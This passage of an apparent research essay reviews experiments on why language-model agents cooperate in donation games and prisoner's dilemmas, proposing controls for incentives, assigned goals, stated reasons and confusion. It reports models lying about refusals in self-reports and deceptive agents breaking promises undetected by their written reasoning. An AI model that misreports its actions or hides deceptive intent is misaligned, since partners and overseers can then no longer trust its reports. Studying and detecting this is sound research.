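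When the signal had no agreed meaning, o4-mini explained a refusal by saying that a signal nobody could interpret would earn it nothing later, which is what an agent that follows incentives should consider. GPT-4o Mini gave 99 per cent of the time in this version, compared with 36 per cent when there was no signal. It may have guessed what the signal meant, or reacted only to the prospect of being judged. To keep approval out of the prompt, an experimenter could define 1 as "the donor gave" and 0 as "the donor kept".

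The honesty rates also need careful interpretation. They measure how often donors reported their own action truthfully, but a donor that has just given has no reason to lie. A model that always gives can therefore score 100 per cent without ever having to report that it didn't give, as DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner did.

The share of refusals that donors admit is a better measure. If donors that gave always said so, GPT-4o Mini admitted almost none of its refusals and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite admitted about two-thirds, although the two models' honesty rates are nearly the same. On the same assumption, Llama 4 Maverick lied about every refusal.

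Self-reports also reduced giving for most models, lowering the average from 86 to 58 per cent. In one explanation, Qwen3-235B reasoned that it could safely refuse and claim to have given, because nobody had a record yet. This was wrong because the recipient's account would stay in the log, where every later partner could read it.

### Records instead of gossip

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, gives agents records of past actions instead of opinions. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four dilemmas. The prompts label the actions A0, A1 and so on, and instruct each agent to maximise its own points. Each agent gives a probability for each action, and the software samples the move from these probabilities. With three repeats of every combination, the six models made more than 50,000 decisions.

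On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.072 with no mechanism to support cooperation and 0.587 when they kept the same partner. When partners changed, the models averaged 0.321 if agents saw their partner's last three rounds, and 0.227 if agents also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

Two other mechanisms did better than both repetition and records. Agents averaged 0.695 when they could delegate their move to a mediator that follows a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. They averaged 0.801 when they could sign binding contracts that attach payments to actions.

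The poor result for deeper histories is surprising, because in theory they should help. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deeper histories can sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the records go back without limit. For the partner's own record alone, or for records that go back only a few rounds, they prove a weaker result, in which cooperation may depend on threats that no agent would want to carry out. The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds, so those with deeper histories had more to read but still could not always tell whether an old defection was justified.

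The harm from deeper histories also depends on the game and its parameters. Agents did worse with deeper histories in all four dilemmas, but the largest loss was in the trust game, where the rescaled average fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of record length and continuation probability, and the two kinds of record produced nearly the same average payoff across the five (1.436 and 1.437 points).

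### Less cooperation with proven cooperators

The models cooperated less with changing partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This seems backwards, since a good record should encourage cooperation.

A general decline in cooperation after the first round could explain why agents cooperate less with proven cooperators than with newcomers. Newcomers appear only in the first round, while proven cooperators appear only later, when some partners have already defected. Suppose an agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time in the first round, and afterwards 50 per cent of the time with cooperators and 10 per cent with defectors. It responds sensibly to its partners' records, but it still cooperates most with newcomers.

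The models took records into account, since they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. But a partner's good record is not enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because an agent that doubts whether later partners will act on its own record has little reason to cooperate, even with a reliable partner.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by starting agents in, say, round 5 with a prepared history. The agent's own past is the same in every condition, but its partner is a newcomer, an agent that has just cooperated or one that has just defected. If the agent still prefers the newcomer to the cooperator, fading optimism cannot be the reason.

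### Why gossip worked better than records

The two studies differ in many ways besides their use of gossip or records, even in their simplest games, so together they are only weak evidence that models respond well to gossip and badly to records.

| | ALIGN's donation game | CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating, and benefit to the partner | 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Weight on the future | Discount factor of 0.99 | Continuation probability of 0.8 |
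| Population | Copies of one model | Six models mixed together |
| Information | All messages so far | Actions from the last three rounds |
| Names of the actions | "Cooperate" and "defect" | "A0" and "A1" |
| Average cooperation | 86% | 41% |

The payoffs alone could explain much of the difference. If an agent that defects loses only the next partner's cooperation, cooperating is worthwhile in ALIGN when the agent thinks the next partner is at least 20 per cent likely to reward a good record. In CoopEval the likelihood must be at least 1/(0.8 × 2), or about 63 per cent. The required likelihood is lower if later partners also punish a defection while it remains visible, but cooperating still takes more trust in CoopEval. Agents there also have less reason to trust their partners, because the partners run on several different models.

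Cooperation also depends on the form of the game. When Zhu and colleagues kept the payoffs and the gossip but had both players choose at once, average cooperation fell from 86 to 65 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 94 to 17 per cent. The simultaneous version also had fewer agents, but it is more like CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma than the donation game is.

The pairing rules, by contrast, should have favoured CoopEval. ALIGN never pairs the same two agents twice, whereas CoopEval draws partners at random in every round. In one of its sample prompts, an agent meets the same partner twice in a row, so direct reciprocity could have added to the effect of reputation.

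So neither study shows that gossip works better than records. A test would have to keep the models and the game the same and change only the form of the information, for example by replacing each line of the record with an accurate written report.

### Which refusals count against a donor

Reputation also depends on how agents judge one another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helps or refuses to help another. The models were told whether the other person had a good or bad reputation, and had to assign a good or bad reputation to the person who helped or refused.

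Nearly all of them agreed that it is good to help a recipient with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about recipients with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compare these answers with four rules from the theory of indirect reciprocity, and simulate how much a population would cooperate under each rule if everyone held the same opinions.

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing someone with a bad reputation | Simulated cooperation |
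|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and within most families the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its rule produced the most cooperation when opinions were public but almost none when each simulated player formed a private opinion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image score, produced only moderate cooperation, but cooperation fell less when opinions were private.

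These rules determine what a self-interested donor should do. If witnesses judge by image score, a donor may give to a known defector only to protect its own reputation, so such a gift is not necessarily over-cooperation. Under stern judging, a donor that makes the same gift loses both a unit and its good reputation.

An experimenter can ask the model under test for these verdicts before running any games. The prompt needs care, because telling models to maximise cooperation moved every model on which Pires and colleagues tried it towards image score. Nearly all the models also gave different verdicts depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. ALIGN's agents had names such as John, Kate and Max, but labels such as "Agent 4" would avoid this problem.

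### When reputation decides who meets whom

Some systems let agents use reputations to choose their partners as well as their actions. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a framework in which each agent describes every partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent updates this reputation after meeting the partner or hearing gossip, then decides whether to stay connected. Agents also write down how they think others see them.

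Ren and colleagues tried this in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing scenario and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed unless the agents used RepuNet. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

This result is promising for sustaining cooperation, but it is weaker evidence of why the agents cooperate. Agents that stay connected can meet again, so direct reciprocity may be at work. An agent that writes about its own reputation may also behave better because doing so reminds it to. Cooperation fell when Ren and colleagues removed any one component, which shows that each contributes, but not whether it does so by changing incentives or by prompting good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also object that some of RepuNet's agents were altruistic from the start.

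RepuNet's agents could choose whether to gossip, and they preferred to share good news. When nobody mentions an agent, later partners therefore cannot tell whether it is a newcomer or a defector. ALIGN avoids this ambiguity by requiring a message after every interaction.

### Separating reputation-building from kindness

Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in people in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game* (2009). Only half of the participants had a public score at any time. Participants without a score could not build a reputation by helping, so they must have had another motive when they helped. Some of them still rewarded others who had been helpful, but the chance to build a reputation also had a substantial effect on helping.

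The design transfers easily to language models. The software publishes reports about half of the donors and tells each donor whether it belongs to that half. Every donor can see the recipient's report, if there is one. Suppose donors with a public record give to recipients in good standing 90 per cent of the time, and donors without one do so 30 per cent of the time. The 60-point difference measures reputation-building. If donors without a record give to recipients in bad standing only 10 per cent of the time, another 20 points reflect a tendency to reward good conduct, and the remaining 10 reflect generosity towards anyone.

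The experimenter can make an even closer comparison by copying an agent mid-game, as in the test of last-round behaviour, and telling only one copy that its action will be recorded.

Hiding half of the records weakens the incentive to give. Self-interested donors who see no record never give, so a good reputation earns a gift only when the next donor sees a record, which happens about half the time. If refusing loses the donor one such chance, giving is worthwhile when ½γb ≥ c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for γ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so a discount factor of 0.99 is still high enough but 0.3 no longer is.

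### A placebo for gossip

Engelmann and Fischbacher's design alone does not rule out politeness as a motive, because a donor whose conduct is recorded may also expect someone to comment on it. An experimenter can test for this with a placebo in which the recipient writes a message that no future partner reads.

In the placebo condition, the donor's prompt could read: "The recipient will write a message about your choice. No agent will ever see it." In the gossip condition, the second sentence would become "Every later partner will see it." A third condition has no messages. In the placebo, giving cannot earn a future reward, so a self-interested donor should behave as it does in the condition without messages. The following rates are invented to show how to read the results.

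| No message | Message that nobody reads | Message that later partners read | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95% | The agent gives to earn future gifts |
| 0% | 90% | 95% | The agent gives because someone will comment |
| 0% | 40% | 95% | Both motives contribute |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | The agent gives regardless, or has misread the game |

Donors also read different messages under real gossip than under the placebo. From a log full of praise for generous agents, a donor may learn what the group expects, or it may imitate the examples. The experimenter can control for this by combining the placebo with Engelmann and Fischbacher's design. Every recipient writes a message, but the software publishes the messages about only half of the donors. All donors read the same log, and each knows whether the message about its own choice will appear there.

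The combined design also controls for the risk that a refusal comes back to the donor through a chain of other refusals. That risk is the same whether or not the software publishes the message about the donor, so the difference between the two groups would still measure the effect of later partners reading it.

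## Telling agents what to want, and reading their reasons

The predictions so far assume that each agent pursues only its own payoff. But a payoff is an incentive only for an agent that is trying to earn it, so the results also depend on the goals the experimenter gives the agents.

Suppose a donor values each unit the recipient gains at a fraction α of one of its own. Giving is then worth αb − c to the donor even if nobody reciprocates, so the donor should give when α ≥ c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. In a known last round, giving is therefore a mistake for a selfish donor (α = 0), which loses 1, but the best choice for a donor that wants to maximise the group's total (α = 1), which gains 4.

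### Assigned goals and default behaviour

In their prompt, Zhu and colleagues define a self-interested, far-sighted and rational agent as one whose utility is only its own expected payoff, who maximises the discounted total over all remaining rounds, and who always picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own points. They note the standard assumption that an agent's utility covers everything it cares about, and that their games would not be real dilemmas without it.

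If an agent with such a prompt never gives when giving cannot raise its payoff, this shows only that it can follow a selfish instruction. To find out what it would do for an operator who just asks it to handle some purchases, an experimenter has to leave the goal out of the prompt, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did.

A prompt that assigns no goal can still imply one. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt never instructs the model to maximise anything, but it describes the total number of points as the model's "final reward". Experimenters should therefore publish the full prompt, even for a condition with no assigned goal.

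### Crossing the instruction with the incentive

An experimenter can combine three sets of instructions with two incentive conditions to measure both what a model does by default and how well it serves an assigned goal. One group of agents gets only the rules. A second is also told: "Your only goal is to maximise your own total units. Other agents' units matter only if they affect yours." A third is told: "Your only goal is to maximise the total units of all agents." Each group plays once where cooperating can increase an agent's own total, such as an open-ended game with gossip and a discount factor of 0.99, and once where it cannot, such as a known last round.

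Agents with the prosocial goal should give in both conditions. Agents with the selfish goal should give only where giving can benefit them, provided they expect others to reward a good reputation. There is no correct answer for agents without a goal, so their choices show the model's default.

The following rates are invented. In each pair, the first number is the cooperation rate when cooperating cannot benefit the agent, and the second is the rate when it can.

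| Agent | No goal | Selfish goal | Prosocial goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, 90% | 0%, 95% | 95%, 95% | Pursues its own payoff by default, but accepts another goal |
| 2 | 90%, 95% | 0%, 95% | 95%, 95% | Is generous by default, but serves a selfish goal well |
| 3 | 90%, 95% | 0%, 5% | 95%, 95% | Treats a selfish goal as an order to defect, or expects nothing from others |
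| 4 | 90%, 95% | 85%, 95% | 95%, 95% | Refuses the selfish role, or does not see that giving is costly |
| 5 | 40%, 45% | 80%, 85% | 30%, 35% | Has probably mistaken penalties for rewards |

A researcher who used only a selfish instruction could not distinguish agent 1 from agent 2, although the two would behave very differently for an operator who assigned no goal. With only the first number in each pair, the researcher could not distinguish agent 2 from agent 3.

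Agent 4 needs a follow-up question. The experimenter can show another copy of the model the same situation and ask which action would earn the donor more. If that copy answers "keep" while the copy in the game gives, the model understands the payoffs and is declining the role. Its gifts then count as general cooperativeness because they do not serve the objective in the prompt. The experimenter should report such refusals and keep those runs in the results, since dropping them would make the model look more obedient than it is.

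*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the study with the common pool and the possible catastrophe, filled two of the six cells. When it added a sentence about cash, two models almost stopped contributing. That rules out agent 4's pattern for those models, but it does not show whether they resemble agent 2 or agent 3.

### Nine sentences that change the strategy

Pal and colleagues tested many more instructions, but only in a repeated game without a known end, where cooperating can be in a player's own interest. They added one sentence at a time to their prisoner's dilemma prompt and measured each model's strategy again. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

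| Added sentence | Resulting strategies |
|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Four models always defected, and Llama 3.3 played Grim |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | All five switched to constant defection, though GPT-5 and Llama hesitated in the first round |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost always, Llama played Grim, and GPT-5 played a partly random win-stay, lose-shift |
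| "Think about winning" | Much the same as for the previous sentence |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Claude and GPT-4o always cooperated, and the others played Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | All five played something like Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | All five played something like Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Four always cooperated, and Llama played Forgiver |
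| "Play like a pro" | Claude moved to win-stay, lose-shift and Llama to Grim, with little change in the others |

The first and third sentences sound alike but set different goals. An agent that wants to outscore its partner gains a 5-point lead by exploiting it, and no lead from mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Future cooperation wouldn't add to its lead, so it should always defect. An agent that wants to maximise its own points earns 3 a round from mutual cooperation and only 1 from mutual defection, so it has good reason to cooperate if the game is likely to continue.

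Only GPT-5 clearly treated the two goals differently. It always defected when told to outscore its partner, but was still willing to cooperate when told to maximise its own points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected under both goals. Constant defection is an equilibrium, so it is not irrational in itself. But all three models had used cooperative strategies before Pal and colleagues added the sentence, and neither the payoffs nor the information about the partner had changed. "Maximise your own points" may have prompted them to play a ruthless character, like agent 3 in the invented table.

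This is a problem for any study that tells agents to be selfish and tests only conditions where cooperating cannot raise an agent's own payoff. A model that defects whenever its prompt contains the word "selfish" would get a perfect score.

The instruction does not always have this effect. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models much the same goal, and the models still achieved about three-quarters of the possible gains in the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners. Most of these models were newer than the ones Pal and colleagues tested, and the prompt stated the probability that the game would continue. All but one of the agents also wrote out their reasoning before choosing, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. Any of these differences could explain the result.

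The wording can make the intended goal clearer. Zhu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma adds that an agent may raise other agents' payoffs when doing so increases its own expected return. This tells the model that a selfish agent may cooperate, without telling it when.

### Does Claude resist a selfish role?

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that only partly followed an instruction to be selfish. Three agents played a public goods game that they knew would last ten rounds. In each round, every agent either put 10 units into a pot or kept them. The software then multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the agents. The prompts gave agents a cooperative or a selfish personality.

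With the selfish personality, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 per cent of the time, Mistral Large about 1 per cent and GPT-4o never, so all three almost always followed the selfish instructions. Huynh and colleagues conclude that Claude has the strongest prosocial bias and keeps some of it under these instructions. But the one-point gap between Claude and Mistral is too small to support a claim about training, especially as Claude's behaviour varied a lot between runs.

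The experiment also had no condition in which a selfish agent should contribute. Paying in 10 units returned only 3.67, 6.67 or 9.67 to the payer, depending on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 3.3, the same payment would return 11, and an agent that still kept its money would be following the word "selfish" instead of its own interests.

Contributions generally rose with the multiplier, which Huynh and colleagues describe as consistent with game theory. Concern for others would explain this better than self-interest. A contribution of 10 gives each of the other two agents 10r/3, where r is the multiplier, and leaves the contributor with a net loss of 10 − 10r/3. If an agent values a unit received by another agent at α times a unit of its own, contributing is worthwhile when α ≥ (3 − r)/(2r). This threshold is 0.86 at the lowest multiplier, 0.25 at the middle one and 0.02 at the highest.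 An agent with moderate concern for others would start to contribute as the multiplier rose, while a purely selfish one would have no direct reason to contribute at any of the three.

The language of the prompt also mattered. With the cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral behaved almost identically in both. A goal assigned in one language may therefore have a different effect in another.

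### Can DeepSeek-V3.1 be both altruistic and selfish?

Two studies seem to disagree about DeepSeek-V3.1. In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, neither its chat version nor its reasoning version ever donated when there was no gossip. But in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) class the DeepSeek models they tested, including V3.1, as "Altruistic Optimizers", which put the collective good first even when that leaves them worse off.

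Li and colleagues placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its block was half full, and fell by 0.02 for each resident above that level and by 0.04 for each resident short of it. At each step, agents could stay or move.

If an agent moves from a block of 20 people, where satisfaction is 0.80, to a block of 30, its new block will have 31 residents and a satisfaction of 0.88, so the agent gains 0.08. The 19 people it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and its 30 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, a total loss of 1.36. An agent therefore needs very little altruism to prefer staying, since giving others' satisfaction 6 per cent of the weight of its own is enough.

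The instructions differed even more than the games. Li and colleagues told each agent to consider both its own utility and that of the whole system, and let it decide how to balance them. Zhu and colleagues told each agent that only its own payoff counted. The same model could follow both instructions by staying put in the first study and keeping its unit in the second, as agents 1 and 2 in the invented table would.

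The label "altruistic" is still somewhat meaningful as a comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini received the same ambiguous instruction and gave more weight to their own utility, at least until a public message board exposed them to social norms. The study therefore shows that models differ in how they balance their own utility against the group's when the instruction leaves that open, but not that DeepSeek-V3.1 would sacrifice its own payoff without being asked to consider the group.

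### Hints and notes

Zhu and colleagues gave the agents in their donation game two aids besides an objective: a hint about how to find an equilibrium and a memory of the agents' own written reflections. The researchers removed each aid in turn. The table gives the percentage of turns in which agents cooperated in open-ended games with gossip.

| Model | Donation game, both aids | Donation game, no hint | Donation game, no reflections | Prisoner's dilemma, both aids | Prisoner's dilemma, no hint |
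|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 98 | 99 | 68 | 85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 58 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 46 | 0 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 69 | 0 | 49 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 91 | 98 | 23 | 25 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither the reflections nor the hint is the main cause of cooperation. This holds for the first four models, which cooperated at least as much, or nearly as much, without these aids, but not for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which stopped giving when the reflections were removed. Kimi-K2's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell from 70 to 14 per cent without the hint.

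Agents in the condition without the hint also received some guidance. The standard instructions told them to ask themselves whether deviating at this step would improve their total expected payoff, which is close to the test the hint describes.

The two collapses to zero may exaggerate how much each agent changed. If the first few donors refuse, the gossip log fills with reports of refusals, and later donors have little reason to give. A small change in agents' opening moves could therefore stop all giving. Starting agents with and without reflections from the same favourable log would show whether individual decisions depend on the notes.

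Gemini's rise without reflections is just as hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues removed the reflections only in a game where giving can benefit the giver, so Gemini may have become better at following its incentives or more generous. Repeating the test in a game with a known end would distinguish between these explanations.

### What stated reasons can show

Many experimenters also ask agents to explain their choices, and some explanations are precise enough to check. When the discount factor was 0.5, one agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner valued cooperating at about 2 and defecting at about −0.333. The first figure is (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). The second is −γ²c/(1 − γ²), the return to a donor that refuses once, never receives another gift and still gives at every later turn. A self-interested donor would stop giving after refusing and get 0, which is still less than the return from cooperating.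 However, agents running on this model refused in 20 per cent of their turns at that discount factor, so the calculation cannot account for all their choices.

Other explanations reveal mistakes. An agent running on GPT-4o Mini partly justified a gift by saying that the recipient might trust it and cooperate later, although under the rules the two would never meet again. Tewolde and colleagues found GPT-4o agents that recognised the dominant action but submitted a randomised choice to "stay unpredictable". Such an agent would look partly generous if judged only by its cooperation rate.

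Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check each agent's reasoning for 15 predefined kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own utility and looking for an equilibrium. Under the two reputation systems, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions. They almost never cited competitiveness, dislike of inequality or conformity to social norms.

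Tewolde and colleagues take the common justifications as evidence that modern models understand how cooperation can serve a selfish goal. The models' behaviour supports this better than their explanations do, because agents told to "maximise your own points" are likely to mention their own points whatever drives their choice. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues gave agents the hint, they also asked them to explain why their choice was consistent with equilibrium reasoning, so the agents' references to equilibrium partly reflect the request.

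A true explanation can also be incomplete, because a model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Working out whether to give in a donation game takes only a few lines of algebra, so a capable model may not need to write them out. The model may also have taken reputation into account even if its explanation never mentions it.

### Promises, private reasoning and activations

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared what agents promised with what they did. Two copies of the open model Gemma-3-12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length. After each decision, an agent could send a non-binding message for its partner to read before the next one. The software reversed one action in ten at random, so a defection might be an accident. Each agent had a private personality that was neutral,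 benevolent or deceptive.

Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of theirs, and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. The reliability of a promise therefore depended on the agent's instructions, which its partner could not see.

The deceptive agents' private reasoning was no more revealing than their messages. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in that reasoning, and the classifiers detected the intention to break a promise no better than chance. The reasoning may still have contained clues, because counting words misses much of what a careful reader would notice.

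A classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, perfectly separated broken promises from accidental defections. But the agent had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 promises. The researchers also recorded the activations as the model declared its move, so the classifier may have detected the move itself rather than an earlier plan to deceive.

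Asking agents to write something can also change how they play. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. These agents both sent and received messages, so either could have caused the increase. The reflections in the donation game also had large effects, in opposite directions for Kimi-K2 and Gemini. An experimenter who collects explanations should therefore include a condition that asks only for the action, and check that the cooperation rates match.

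### Testing a reason by removing what it cites

A stated reason implies a prediction that can be tested. If an agent says it gives because gifts will come back to it later, it should stop giving when they no longer can. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues allow a few such tests, although they did not design the experiments for this purpose.

| Model | Stated reason | What changed | Giving before and after |
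|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Gives because future gifts outweigh the cost | Discount factor cut from 0.99 to 0.1 | 100%, then 0% |
| o4-mini | Refuses because the 1 or 0 has no agreed meaning | Agents agree on what the digits mean | 20%, then 99% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Gives because building trust raises its long-run payoff | Discount factor cut from 0.99 to 0.1 | 99%, then 100% |

The first two models changed their behaviour in line with the reasons they gave. GPT-4o Mini did not, so its choice did not depend on the benefit it cited. Its explanation comes from the version of the game with self-reports, while the rates come from the standard game. A stricter test would use the same version for both.

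A failed test shows only that the cited benefit was not necessary for the gift. The stated reason may still be real, because an agent may give both to earn future gifts and because it likes to help. Removing the future gifts would then leave its behaviour unchanged. An agent that passes the test may still not have reasoned as it described. It may have learned to associate a low discount factor with defection without comparing any payoffs.

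Testing a change that should not affect the agent's behavior helps with that last problem. An agent that compares payoffs should stop giving when the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1, but not when it falls from 0.99 to 0.9. If it gives less in both cases, it is probably reacting to the lower number rather than to its effect on payoffs.

The cleanest version starts from one recorded decision. The experimenter saves the conversation up to that point, changes only the feature the agent cited as its reason, and asks again many times. For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused to give, citing in part the lack of any history. The experimenter could insert a short log in which donors with good reports receive gifts. If the agent still refuses, the missing history did not cause the refusal.

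## Ruling out misunderstanding, recognition and software faults

A gift that brings the donor no benefit may reflect kindness, but it may also occur because the donor misread the payoffs, repeated a response to a well-known game that it learned in training, or returned no answer and the software filled one in. The same faults can make a cooperative model look selfish. Comparing conditions does not rule them out, because a model may misread one prompt and understand the next, and the difference would look like a response to incentives.

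### Kindness or confusion

Economists first met this problem in experiments with people. In a standard public goods game, a selfish player should contribute nothing and cannot contribute less, so every mistake counts as altruism, as *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* points out. The donation game has the same weakness. A selfish donor that chose at random in a fifth of its turns would cooperate 10 per cent of the time.

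Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, separated confusion from kindness by paying some participants according to their rank instead of their earnings in the game. A contribution still raises the group's total earnings, but it lowers the contributor's rank and cannot improve everyone's, so confusion is the only remaining reason to contribute. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free-riding but contributed out of kindness.

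The equivalent for a model is an instruction to outscore the others. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 responded to such an instruction with Grim, which can only tie with a partner that keeps cooperating. Llama had either failed to account for this or disregarded the instruction.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) instead replaced the other players with computers. A person who contributes to a group of computers helps nobody, so those contributions measure confusion. Because a language model's usual partners are also software, its prompt should say that the partner is a fixed script and that nobody receives the script's points.

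### Asking the model about the game

The easiest control is to quiz the models about the game. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) developed such a quiz in *Nicer Than Humans* for Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now old models. They asked questions in every round of three 100-round prisoner's dilemma games against a random opponent. The questions covered the rules (what a player earns from a given pair of moves), the history (what a player did in round 5) and the running totals.

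Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent. Llama 2 had trouble with totals when it had to add up the history itself, but its answers were almost perfect once the prompt stated the sums. Fontana and colleagues had revised the prompt to improve comprehension. This is safer than revising it until the agents cooperate, which would determine the result the experiment is meant to measure.

They also found a misunderstanding that resembled forgiveness. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. But when its prompt contained the whole history, it gradually started cooperating again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The other two models behaved the same with either length of history.

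Their quiz had no question about when the game ends, and a study of incentives should include one. The questions below suit a donation game with gossip, where donating costs 1 and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round.

| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| If you give, how does your own total change this round? | It falls by 1 | Misreading the cost |
| Is a higher total better or worse for you? | Better | Taking gains for penalties |
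| What did your partner do the last time it was a donor? | Whatever the log shows | Losing track of the history |
| Will you meet this recipient again? | No | Expecting direct repayment |
| Who will read the report about your choice? | All later partners | Missing the reputational incentive |
| What is the chance of another round after this one? | 90 per cent, in round 3 and in round 12 | Believing that the end is getting closer |

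The experimenter should ask these questions in a copy of the conversation. Asking them in the original may teach the agent how to play, and asking who reads the reports may encourage it to give.

### A partner that never forgives

An agent can pass such a quiz and still be unable to work out which strategy earns the most. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, showed this with people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot. The participants knew that the robot would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Before starting, they had to correctly answer questions about the payoffs, the robot and the chance of another round, and in every round the screen showed what the robot was about to do.

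In this design, participants can't be motivated by kindness to a partner or be unsure what the partner will do, and they have only one best strategy. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, the usual formula for Grim gives a threshold of (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5. Participants should cooperate in every round if the continuation probability is above 0.5 and never if it is below.

Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice in all 48 decisions. First-round cooperation among the students rose with the continuation probability, from about 10 per cent at 0.1 to 76 per cent at 0.7. But at 0.4 more than half of both groups cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more. About half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the robot never cooperates again once a player has defected. Others cooperated at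 first, then defected in a round they seemed to guess would be the last. Duffy and colleagues attribute the errors to inattention. In their account, people who find the problem hard fall back on what usually works outside the laboratory.

A language model could fall back on its training in the same way. An experimenter can run the robot test on one by reusing the scripted Grim partner from the sweep of continuation probabilities and asking for a move in four situations: the first round, round 3 and round 12 after steady cooperation, and any round after the model's own defection. Each situation can start from a prepared history, so the model doesn't need to play whole games.

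As in that sweep, a second set of payoffs should move the threshold. Lowering the temptation payoff from 120 to 90 moves it to 0.25. The table gives the expected total points for always cooperating and always defecting.

| Continuation probability | Cooperate | Defect, temptation 120 | Best choice | Defect, temptation 90 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83 | 123 | Defect | 93 | Defect |
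| 0.25 | 100 | 130 | Defect | 100 | Either |
| 0.33 | 112 | 135 | Defect | 105 | Cooperate |
| 0.40 | 125 | 140 | Defect | 110 | Cooperate |
| 0.67 | 227 | 181 | Cooperate | 151 | Cooperate |
| 0.70 | 250 | 190 | Cooperate | 160 | Cooperate |

The rows for 0.33 and 0.40 are the most useful because changing one number reverses the right answer. Once the model has defected, it should keep defecting in every row. Its choices in rounds 3 and 12 should match. If it defects only in round 12, it is probably guessing when the game will end, as some of the human participants did.

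Duffy and colleagues chose Grim over tit-for-tat because cooperating after a defection can be sensible against tit-for-tat, which makes errors harder to identify.

If a model cooperates with the robot at 0.1 as often as it does with other agents, kindness towards those agents probably doesn't explain either result. If it defects against the robot but cooperates with agents under the same payoffs, the difference must come from its concern for them or its expectations about them.

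### Recognising a famous game

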